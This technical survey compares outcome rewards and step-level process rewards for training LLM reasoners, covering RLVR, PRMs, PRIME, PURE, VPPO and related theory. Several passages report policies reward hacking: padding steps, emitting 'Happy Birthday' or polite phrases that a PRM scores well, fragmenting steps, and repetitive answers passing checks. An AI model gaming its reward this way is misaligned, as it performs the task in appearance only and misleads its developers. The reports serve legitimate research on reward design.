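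Kim (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, combined credit for the whole proof with credit for individual tactics, based on which tactics were sound and where the first failure came. With two existing theorem-proving models, this beat training on outcomes alone in most settings. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reported weaker results with three other rewards computed from Lean. The plain success-or-failure reward gave a score of 68.4%. Adding a reward based on the number of tactics helped slightly, while rewards based on how much each tactic automates and on how many goals it removes did slightly worse than the plain reward. A count of goals can be exact and still undervalue a good step, because a proof by cases begins by creating more goals.

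*VeriLogic* (2026) compared rewards on logic problems translated into a formal language. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 92.70% with one reward for the whole response and 93.67% with separate credit for different paths of its reasoning, a difference of roughly 16 questions out of 1,700. On this evidence, exact step rewards are mildly useful where they exist. None of these experiments suggests that R1-Zero would have failed with step rewards or gained much from them.

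The advantage of an exact answer check over a learned score seems to depend on how long training lasts. Uesato and colleagues got a lower error with ORM scores (31.2%) than with checked answers (35.0%) when the policy gave a single answer. Gao, Xu and colleagues found that adding an ORM to an exact check made no difference. But these were short runs that changed their policies fairly little. R1-Zero's policy changed much more, which would have given a learned score more time to go wrong. The exactness of the reward probably explains more of R1-Zero's success than the decision to reward only answers.

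An exact check also has to cover the task. *VerIF* (2025) trained a model to follow instructions with hard constraints, which a Python script can check, and soft constraints, which need a language model's judgement. Using scripts alone produced a much worse model than using both scripts and a language model, probably because about 78% of the constraints were soft. Using the language model alone raised the training reward more, but the trained model was again worse than with both. *VerIF* suggests that the language model judge may have been easier to hack.

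Training against a verifier is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced it by taking the usual method for training on human preferences and replacing the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verified answer and nothing otherwise. Verifiable rewards aren't entirely separate from learned ones, since Kimi k1.5 used a trained model to check mathematics answers. In spot checks, a version of that checker that reasoned before giving its verdict was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% for one that only gave a score.

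In ordinary mathematics, the two differences go together because an answer key gives an exact check on the answer, and no exact check on the steps takes as little work. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) does, however, compute step rewards by checking the answers that partial solutions lead to. *VeriGate* frames the problem as how to add step feedback while keeping the check reliable. A developer with an answer key has good reason to reward answers, but that doesn't mean rewarding steps is inherently worse.

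### Solutions that recover from a mistake

Du and colleagues argued for outcome rewards on grounds that would hold even if steps could be judged perfectly. Suppose a model is partway through a solution and can take either a sound step or a mistaken one. A perfect value function, which gives the exact chance of success from every point, would rate the sound step higher, so training would penalise the mistaken one. But the mistaken step lets the model practise noticing an error and recovering from it. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a solution that contains a mistake, corrects it and ends with the right answer gets full credit.

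Here is such a solution to the milk problem:

1. This morning she got 68 − 18 = 50 gallons.
2. Altogether she had 200 gallons.
3. She sold 24 gallons and kept 176.
4. Wait, 24 gallons is what she had left, so she sold 176.
5. She earned 176 × 3.50 = 616 dollars.

An answer check gives this solution a 1. Uesato and colleagues' labelling rule counts every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, so the steps score 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the correction in step 4 gets the same zero as the mistake it corrects. Lightman and colleagues' labellers usually stopped at the first negative step, so their PRM had few examples of good corrections to learn from. This is a serious defect when the policy is supposed to write thousands of tokens, trying approaches and abandoning those that fail.

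The argument is weaker against value functions, which were its actual target. Say the sound step leads to a right answer 90% of the time, the mistaken step 40% of the time, and the policy chooses each equally often. Its average success rate is 65%, so a perfect value function gives the mistaken step an advantage of 0.40 − 0.65 = −0.25. Now use only the final answer, and subtract the same average. The mistaken step gets +0.35 in the 40% of cases where the model recovers and −0.65 in the other 60%, which averages

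$$0.4 \times 0.35 - 0.6 \times 0.65 = -0.25$$

The outcome reward therefore discourages the mistake just as much on average, but with more noise. The value function would also assign credit specifically to step 4, because the correction raises the chance of success.

The hypothesis may still be partly right. A value function measures how well the current policy recovers from mistakes, and early in training that policy may recover badly from mistakes that a better one would handle easily. Noisier rewards might keep it trying to recover for longer. Du and colleagues also said that they cared less about accuracy on the training problems than about strategies that would carry over to new ones. They presented all this as a hypothesis, and the growth of "wait" in R1-Zero's solutions is consistent with it but does not test it.

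Not every PRM would punish a recoverable mistake. A hard rollout label marks a step as positive if at least one continuation from it reaches the correct answer. With eight continuations, each with a 40% chance of success, step 3 would be labelled positive 98% of the time. Human labellers could also mark corrections as good steps. The argument applies to one common way of scoring steps, which was the one used for the best human-labelled datasets.

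### How much more data answers need

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions, training with one reward per solution doesn't need vastly more data than training with a reward for each step.

They mainly study a learner with a fixed dataset of solutions written by some reference policy. Each solution has H steps, and H is called the horizon. Process data includes the true reward for every step, while outcome data includes only the total. In either case, the learner wants to know how well some other policy would do, so the dataset has to contain enough of the things that the other policy would try. This is the coverage condition, and there are two ways to measure it:

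$$C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\text{ref}}(\tau)}, \qquad C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{s,\,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

Here d is the probability that a policy produces a whole solution τ, or that it reaches a situation s and takes action a there. The superscripts π and ref stand for the new policy and the reference policy.

In a simple example, a walker follows a path with 20 junctions, and each junction looks the same whatever turns came before. The reference policy turns left or right with equal probability, and the new policy always turns left. The reference policy takes the all-left route once in 2²⁰ walks on average, so trajectory coverage, C_traj, is 1,048,576. It turns left half the time at each junction, so step coverage, C_sa, is only 2.

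Process data needs only step coverage, because the learner sees what each turn was worth. The common assumption was that outcome data needs trajectory coverage, which can be exponentially worse. Jia and colleagues show that step coverage is enough for outcome data too. Their learner picks the step rewards whose sums best match the totals in the data, then passes these to any algorithm designed for step rewards. With n solutions, and up to a constant factor, the error in its estimate of the new policy's value is at most

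$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the allowed chance of failure.

A learner that fits the totals can still misjudge individual steps, for example by overrating the early ones and underrating the late ones by the same amount. But such errors can cancel only in limited ways, because many solutions pass through the same intermediate point with different beginnings and endings. For the totals to keep fitting, the errors must cancel for nearly every combination of beginning and ending. The error must therefore be nearly the same for every beginning that leads to that point, and likewise for every ending that follows it.

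n has to grow with H³ to hold the error fixed as solutions get longer. Theorists consider this polynomial growth modest compared with 2^H, but it can still be large in practice. The factor is 1,000 for 10 steps and a trillion for 10,000 tokens. These factors come from an upper bound, so the real requirement may be far lower. Jia and colleagues leave tightening the bound to later research.

The bigger difficulty is that two different beginnings never lead a language model to the same situation, because its situation at any moment is everything it has written so far. If the walker at the last junction carried a record of every earlier turn, step coverage would be as bad as trajectory coverage, about a million in both cases. In discussing direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that add one token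 at a time. The comparison between answers and steps still holds, but only because the guarantee for step rewards has become just as poor. Real models generalise across similar contexts, so the intuition might still be right, but the theorem doesn't show that.

The main theorem also doesn't cover computation or optimisation. It bounds how much data a learner needs, assuming the learner can find the best-fitting reward function and then a good policy for it. GRPO does neither explicitly. The theorem also assumes a fixed dataset that already covers good behaviour, so it leaves out the problem of finding a correct solution. Jia and colleagues infer that any gap between the two kinds of training probably comes from the algorithms. That is a reasonable reading, but developers have to use some algorithm, so such a gap would still affect them.

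The safety argument depends most on the assumption that the outcome equals the sum of the true step rewards. An answer check doesn't meet this assumption. The correct and swapped solutions to the milk problem both get 1 for their answers, while their step scores add up to 4 and 2. More outcome data won't recover that difference, because the answer check gives both solutions the same score. The theorem supports training on answers when only the right answer matters.

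### New reasoning or reasoning already there

Perhaps answers were enough because the base model could already reason, and training only had to make it do so more reliably. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to the summary in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that RLVR often improved pass@1 but did not improve pass@k for large k, and sometimes lowered it. Given enough attempts, the base model could solve as many problems as the trained one, or more.

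A made-up example with two problems shows how both can happen. The base model solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to anyone who asks once. It has also lost a solution that the base model could find.

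*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out the two sides of the dispute that followed. Those who think RLVR only draws out existing ability point to the pass@k results and to evidence that training reduces entropy (the variety of the model's outputs). They also argue on theoretical grounds that a policy learning from its own samples gets no reward on a problem it never solves. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLVR can produce new, complex abilities by combining simpler ones.

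The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because making simple steps more reliable can turn a practically impossible problem into a manageable one. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time, it completes a 20-step solution about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. At 95% per step, it succeeds on its first attempt 36% of the time. Someone could call this sharpening an existing ability, since the base model could already do each step, but it would look like a new ability in a pass@256 test.

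When k is large, a model can raise its pass@k score by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 256 times per problem would get about 23% of the problems right. A base model's high pass@k is therefore evidence of hidden reasoning ability only if somebody has checked the reasoning behind its correct answers.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* accepts that standard RLVR tends to stay within the base model's limits, but argues that training on problems in a suitable order can move those limits. Rewards on problems that the model can't yet solve need some outside structure to be informative. Easier problems can provide it by teaching skills that let the model occasionally solve a harder problem, which gives training correct answers to reinforce.

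*VeriLogic* supports the view that models often learn little from the reward. Its model scored 90.00% before reinforcement learning and 92.70% after training with the real outcome reward. Random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, raised the score to 91.94%, more than two-thirds of the same improvement. This result comes from one 8-billion-parameter model that had little room to improve, and R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME is a very different case. Still, a small gain from RLVR isn't by itself evidence that the model learned from the verifier.

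If a pre-trained model already solves a problem some of the time, checking its answers can identify the correct solutions, and training can make them common. Step rewards should then help most on problems where every attempt fails, because they can still distinguish a failed attempt with nine good steps from one with none. However, rollout labels are least reliable on those problems.

### One bit per attempt

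Outcome rewards have a cost that R1-Zero's success makes easy to overlook. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimated it in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries on average

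$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 when p is 50%, about 0.81 at 25% and only 0.08 at 1%.

In pre-training, by contrast, the model learns from every token. Ord estimates that each one provides up to 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits later, once the model predicts text well. A reasoning attempt of 10,000 tokens yields less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks, where he guesses an attempt might take a million tokens, the yield is less than a millionth of a bit per token.

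DeepSeek-AI scored about 5.3 million solutions when training R1-Zero, so by the same arithmetic all the accuracy verdicts carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. That seems very little information for building a method of reasoning, and a much more plausible amount for choosing among methods that the 671-billion-parameter model had already absorbed. This fits the view that pre-training supplied most of the ability, but doesn't prove it, because the limit applies only to the verdicts, and a few verdicts can lead to large changes in a policy's behaviour.

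Ord's figures are upper limits, and a model may not learn everything that pre-training text offers. Information also varies in usefulness. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely is. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow ability, as it did in DeepMind's game-playing systems, which became superhuman at the games they trained on but gained little elsewhere. If so, reasoning models should improve most in the subjects developers train them on and gain fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pre-training runs.

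Step rewards raise the limit on how much information a model can get from each solution, but the gain can be small. If labellers mark only the first mistake in a 1,000-step solution, that label carries at most about 10 bits. This is more than the one bit from an outcome reward but negligible compared with pre-training. Independent labels for all 1,000 steps could carry up to 1,000 bits, but they would cost much more, and labelling errors would reduce the useful information. Ord similarly doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a 32-bit partial-credit score, although the score could in theory carry 32.

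*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord's analysis of OpenAI's reasoning models, estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more computing power at the time of use takes about 10,000 times more computing power for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that the data on scaling reinforcement learning is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. The information argument can't fully explain Ord's estimate. If reinforcement learning were less efficient by a constant factor, it would need more computing power to reach each level, but each further tenfold increase would bring the same gain. For the argument to explain worsening returns, information per token has to fall during training, which happens when solutions grow longer, as R1-Zero's did.

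Longer attempts also make it harder to decide which actions to reward when only the final result is checked. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes an agent that makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and then takes dozens of correct actions. If the task fails, the correct actions get the same penalty as the mistake. Averaging over many attempts can separate them when each attempt is a maths solution that a program grades quickly. It takes much longer when each attempt runs for hours or is slow to check, as DeepSeek-AI had found with software engineering.

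## Step rewards rebuilt from outcomes, 2025 to 2026

In much of the work on step rewards since *DeepSeek-R1*, researchers use outcomes to estimate how much each step of a long attempt contributed to the result. They reward each step accordingly, so nobody has to decide whether it is good reasoning.

### The change in the chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed rewarding each step for the change it makes in the chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose a model completes a solution eight times from the point just before a step, and two completions are right. From the point just after the step, six of eight are right. The chance of success has risen from 0.25 to 0.75, so the step earns +0.5. If q_k is the chance of success after step k, the progress reward is

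$$r_k = q_k - q_{k-1}$$

A soft rollout label would give the same step 0.75, which includes credit for what the earlier steps achieved. Soft labels can therefore rank steps in the wrong order. A step that lowers the chance of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.85 gets a higher label than one that raises it from 0.30 to 0.50.

Progress rewards also cancel when an algorithm adds them up. For a solution with K steps,

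$$(q_1 - q_0) + (q_2 - q_1) + \dots + (q_K - q_{K-1}) = q_K - q_0$$

and q_K is simply 1 or 0, because the solution is finished. The total is therefore the outcome minus the starting chance, however many steps the solution has. An empty step leaves the chance unchanged and earns nothing, so the padding that ruined Gao, Xu and colleagues' policies wouldn't pay if the estimates were accurate.

Like rollout labels, progress rewards let through mistakes that don't stop the model from reaching the right answer. Setlur and colleagues accept this because they think process rewards are meant to produce more right answers, and that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one.

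The chance of success also depends on which model completes the solution. If the policy itself completes it, the progress rewards add nothing to an outcome reward. On average, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward already reinforces each step according to how much it improves the policy's chance of success, so adding the same quantity only makes the update larger. A very strong model doesn't help either, because it can finish correctly from almost anywhere, which makes the progress reward zero for nearly every step.

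Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate model, which they call the prover. One choice is the best of K attempts by the policy, with a perfect check to pick the winner. Suppose a good step raises the policy's own chance from 10% to 20%:

| Prover | Before the step | After the step | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | +0.25 |
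| Best of 64 | 0.999 | 1.000 | +0.001 |

Good steps are easier to distinguish when the prover is moderately better than the policy, but not when it is much better. Setlur and colleagues also found that a weaker prover can improve the policy, as long as the two differ in a useful way.

"Rewarding Progress" trained reward models, called process advantage verifiers, to predict the prover's progress, and tested them with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Adding these rewards in reinforcement learning made training five to six times as sample-efficient as using outcome rewards alone and raised accuracy by more than 6%. The trained policies also solved some hard problems that the starting model had missed even with a very large number of samples. The efficiency figure is not a comparison at equal compute, because it counts training samples but not the many completions needed to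 build the verifier before reinforcement learning starts.

VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues published in the same month, does use the policy's own chance of success. It replaces PPO's value network with the average reward of fresh completions sampled from points inside a solution. According to Setlur and colleagues' argument, this shouldn't change an update's average direction, but it can make each update less noisy, which helps if the value network is poor.

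Generating all those completions takes a lot of compute. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimate that methods of this kind need about ten times as many samples as methods that only generate whole solutions. They ran VinePPO with a 1.1-billion-parameter model on MATH, and 96 training steps took 13.94 hours. Their method, PRIME, took 1.22 hours and reached 18.8% accuracy, against 18.4% for VinePPO. They did not include a run with outcome rewards alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether either method is worth using instead.

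### Token rewards from a model trained on outcomes

PRIME gives every token a reward without generating any extra completions. The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which uses a language model as the reward model and defines its score as a ratio of probabilities. Let π_φ be the reward model and π_ref a frozen copy of the model that training started from. The score of a solution y is

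$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum with one term per token. Training raises the total for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. Each token's term then serves as its reward. If β is 0.05, a token with probability 0.6 under the reward model and 0.3 under the frozen copy gets a reward of 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035.

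The individual token rewards are meaningful because their running total up to a given token equals a kind of average of the scores that the frozen model's continuations from that point would get, with extra weight on the best ones. Each token's reward is the change in this average, so it is a token-level progress reward. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement.

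Each PRIME training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a verifier checks the results.
2. The algorithm drops problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
3. The reward model scores every token, then learns from the new solutions and their outcome labels.
4. The algorithm adds up the rewards from each token onwards, adds the verifier's reward, and compares both with the policy's other solutions to the same problem. It then updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective.

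A PRM that depends on step labels would need new labels each time it was updated, whereas PRIME reuses the answer checks. When Cui and colleagues froze the reward model, it became less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the policy changed. Its accuracy rose when they kept updating it. A reward model that they first trained on 500,000 extra solutions did worse than one that began as a copy of the policy, perhaps because the copy had learned only from solutions like the ones it had to judge.

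Qwen2.5-Math-7B was fine-tuned on worked solutions and then trained with four algorithms for 240 steps each. The table gives the average score on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. The fine-tuned model scored 28.8% before reinforcement learning. RLOO compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. REINFORCE is simpler and makes no such comparison.

| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
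|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |

PRIME improved results in every comparison, by 1.7 to 4.1 points, and the paper's headline comparison had the largest gain. The token rewards worked better as rewards than as a replacement for PPO's value network, where they gave only 36.6%. Dai and colleagues had found the two uses about equally good for code.

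Updating the reward model made each PRIME step slower, at 680 seconds compared with 531 for an outcome-only step. The outcome-only run took about 35 hours to complete 240 steps and scored 36.9%. PRIME scored 36.8% after about 15 hours, 36.5% after 30 and 41.0% after 45, so at 35 hours it was somewhere between 36.5% and 41.0%. The outcome-only score is close to the bottom of that range. The result is clearer for accuracy on the training problems, where PRIME matched the outcome-only run in 40% of the steps, which took about half as long. PRIME was also still 3.7 points ahead when Cui and colleagues extended both runs to 800 steps, so its lead wasn't limited to early training.

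The evidence is thinner for long reasoning, where credit assignment is hardest. Cui and colleagues applied PRIME to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions, following the first stage of DeepScaleR, an existing recipe with outcome rewards. PRIME seems to have done about as well as DeepScaleR's first stage. It raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 28.8% to 32.1% in 447 GPU-hours, while DeepScaleR's first stage had reached 33.9% in roughly 600 GPU-hours on a slightly different chip.

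Cui and colleagues also tried PRIME on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters without the fine-tuning stage, which DeepSeek-AI had skipped for R1-Zero. Scores rose very quickly and then levelled off after about 50 steps. The researchers suspected that this happened because the policy's solutions had become too similar. R1-Zero was still improving after thousands of steps, so PRIME's early speed doesn't establish that it would do better over a long run.

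A reward model like PRIME's is poor at evaluating individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* retrained one on 197,000 solutions with outcome labels, and that model scored 41.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on human labels. PRIME therefore probably helps training by distributing credit slightly better on average, and much less by recognising errors.

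*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to agents, which take a series of actions in an environment. According to the paper, PRIME needs outcomes that are simply right or wrong. The paper instead trains its reward model on pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other, and the model gives each action a log-ratio reward.

### The sum and the minimum

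*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) keeps an ordinary PRM but changes how the algorithm combines its scores. In best-of-N selection, where PRMs had done well, researchers often rate a solution by its worst step. Reinforcement learning usually adds the step rewards instead, so it trains the policy towards a different goal. The paper's method, PURE, uses the minimum score in training too. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and the steps after it get zero.

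Suppose the PRM, which gives negative scores to steps it considers wrong, scores a four-step solution like this:

| Step | PRM score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 (mistake) | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

If the step scores are summed, even the mistake has a positive return, and adding more good-looking steps would raise the total further. Extra steps can't raise the minimum. PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum that multiplies each score by a weight close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the others, so the rest of the algorithm doesn't change.

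With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy's average score had dropped to about 30%, below the base model's 39.5%. The policy had learned to write opening remarks about how to approach a problem, which the PRM scored highly, without solving it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives a similar explanation, that adding up imperfect scores amplifies their errors and the policy exploits the steps that the PRM overrates.

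Cheng and colleagues used about 8,000 MATH problems and compared three kinds of reward on five mathematics benchmarks. The mixed version used the process reward model on every problem and also checked answers on a tenth of them. Using the minimum step reward kept training stable for over 200 steps.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 38.6% | 39.5% |
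| Answer checks on all problems | 40.6% | 43.8% | 48.3% |
| PRM only | 40.3% | 45.6% | 49.3% |
| PRM, plus answer checks on 10% | 43.3% | 47.6% | 53.3% |

The 49.3% in the last column is the paper's figure for the PRM alone, but the five benchmark scores behind it average 48.3%, the same as for answer checks. The mixed version's 53.3% average depends heavily on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where it scored 82.5% and answer checks scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixed version leads by an average of only 0.6 points. The gains of 2.7 and 3.8 points for the other two models are more convincing because they don't depend on a single benchmark.

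Unlike the other methods here, PURE uses a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels instead of outcomes. It is the closest thing so far to a test of human step judgements as a training reward, and the result is better than the failures of 2024 would suggest. A policy trained on those judgements alone did about as well as one trained on answer checks. It also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps, although that count doesn't include the time a second 7-billion-parameter model needs to score each solution.

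The PRM-only runs did well at first, but around step 270 their accuracy fell sharply while the PRM's reward went up. The policy had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A polite phrase contains no mistake, and a PRM of this kind can't take into account that no solution follows, because it scores each step using only the text before it. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone. Checking answers on 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to prevent it.

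However, a small share of answer checks isn't a complete remedy. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards in a mixed run, training collapsed at step 365. Long, repetitive solutions had started to pass the answer check, and neither the verifier nor the PRM penalised the repetition. Within five updates, the policy was repeating itself everywhere.

### The sound part of a failed solution

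GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when every attempt fails. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed a method for this case in *Save the Good Prefix*. They found that 88% of 3,000 wrong solutions from training began with at least one correct step. On average, the first mistake came about a third of the way through.

They then took problems from AIME 2025 and had the model continue from the correct opening of each failed solution. The model had failed eight of the 30 problems in all 32 attempts, yet for each of these eight, at least one opening led to a right answer within 32 continuations. They took this as a sign that the model had the necessary knowledge but made a mistake partway through. But continuing 32 failed solutions 32 times each gives the model up to 1,024 more attempts at a problem, which could explain part of the effect. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time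 has an 85% chance of failing 32 times in a row, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts.

VPPO uses a process reward model (PRM) only to find the first mistake in a wrong solution. It uses the 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues and treats the first step scored below 0.8 as the mistake. Tokens before the mistake get a reward of 0.5, and the rest get 0. In a solution with the right answer, every token gets 1. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average.

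Suppose one of four solutions is right, and in each of the other three the rewarded opening is 30% of the tokens. The group's average reward is (1 + 3 × 0.15)/4 ≈ 0.36. Tokens in the right solution get an advantage of +0.64, those in the openings get +0.14, and those after a mistake get −0.36. If all four solutions are wrong, the average is 0.15, so the openings get +0.35 and the rest get −0.15.

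The policy again learned to exploit the reward. The prompt required numbered steps, and the policy began to split its work into smaller and smaller ones, which put more of the text before the first mistake. Liu and colleagues then stopped rewarding the last part of each opening, up to the length of the question. This greatly reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy.

The table gives the average on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 solutions per problem. The "mixed score" is an older method that adds the average PRM score to the answer check.

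| Model | GRPO with answer checks | Mixed score | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, already tuned | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

VPPO beat answer checks by 1.4 to 1.9 points, and each training step took about 1.1 times as long. Of the methods in this section, VPPO gives the strongest evidence of a gain at nearly equal compute, not counting PRM training. The mixed score did worse than answer checks on all three models, so a PRM that can help when used to locate mistakes can still do harm when its scores are used directly in the reward.

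VPPO also raised pass@128 on the AIME problems from 53.3% to 59.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. If outcome rewards tend to narrow a policy to the solutions it already produces most often, rewarding the early steps of other approaches may preserve more of those approaches.

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a tree of reasoning steps, H layers deep, in which correct paths are rare. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 2^H/H for standard algorithms with outcome rewards, but roughly as H with rewards for correct openings. This is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem, which assumed a dataset that already covers good behaviour. In the tree, the learner has to find a correct path by itself, and each correct opening shortens the search. Liu and colleagues' theorem applies to a simple model of hard problems, so it explains why VPPO might help but can't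 be used to predict by how much.

### Better answers with worse reasoning

The largest gain from step rewards in 2026 was in a very small model. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K using GRPO, without a PRM. A program compared the calculations in each solution with those in GSM8K's written solution. The process reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They kept the number of samples and all other settings the same across runs.

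| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

A 10-point lead at equal compute is far larger than the gains from PRIME or VPPO. But the step reward used a human-written solution to each problem, while the answer check used only a single number. A fairer baseline would also have learned from those solutions, for instance by imitation. The result fits the view that outcome rewards suit models that can already reason.

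The paper's abstract claims that process rewards also made the reasoning more valid, but its own measurements show the opposite. On 45 test questions, 22% of the solutions from the model trained on steps alone were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the model trained on answers and 56% for the untrained model. The mixture with a weight of 0.9 on steps did best, at 60%. Solutions from the model trained on steps alone differed in length from the reference by 6.5 steps on average, against 3.6 for the model trained on answers, and they often contradicted themselves. The counts are small, with about 10 well-formed solutions for steps alone, 18 for answers and 27 for the mixture. Still, they suggest that a reward for steps can raise accuracy while making the working worse, if the reward matches individual calculations and ignores how they fit together.

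### A step checker trained on final verdicts

Outcome labels can also train a much better judge of steps than PRIME's. One crude approach, which FreePRM uses according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, is to give steps provisional labels based on whether the final answer was right. In TIPS, the method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, the judge is a language model that reads a problem and a solution, reasons in writing, labels each step as valid or not, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The step labels don't affect the reward, but GRPO reinforces the entire response, including the reasoning and the labels.

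The method works if checking the steps helps the model reach the right verdict. The paper makes this precise with a lower bound on the information that the written thinking Z carries about the true step labels Y, given the model's first impression R of the solution:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\geq\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

D is the true verdict. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the verdict before any thinking, the second depends on the model's error rate P_e, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which steps were valid. If both verdicts are equally likely at first (1 bit), the model is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the third term is 0.2 bits, the thinking must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps.

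The third term grows when bad steps lead to right answers, so the guarantee is weakest for trace errors.

With 3,200 labelled solutions, TIPS raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. The best of the other trained PRMs in the comparison had 72 billion parameters and scored 78.3, while OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 without special training. The gain depended largely on the written thinking. When a similar model gave only labels, training improved its step judgements by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

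Getting better at verdicts didn't always make a model better at labeling steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, kept improving at verdicts while its step labels peaked early and then got worse, apparently because it had learned to guess the verdict without checking the working. On agent tasks, the gains in finding the first error were smaller, at 2.5 to 5.4 points. An agent can fail by leaving something out, and then no single step is clearly wrong.

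The main experiments tested TIPS as a checker and as a way to choose among eight solutions. It reached 73.3% accuracy when choosing solutions, only half a percentage point more than the same model without the training. The experiments didn't use TIPS to train a policy, and given the history of PRMs, there is good reason not to assume that this would work. A checker that reads the whole solution before labeling the steps should at least be less likely to reward an irrelevant response such as "Happy Birthday".

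### Token rewards from a teacher

A stronger model can supply dense rewards without an answer key. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own solutions and a teacher model computes how probable it would have found each token. The reward for a token is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

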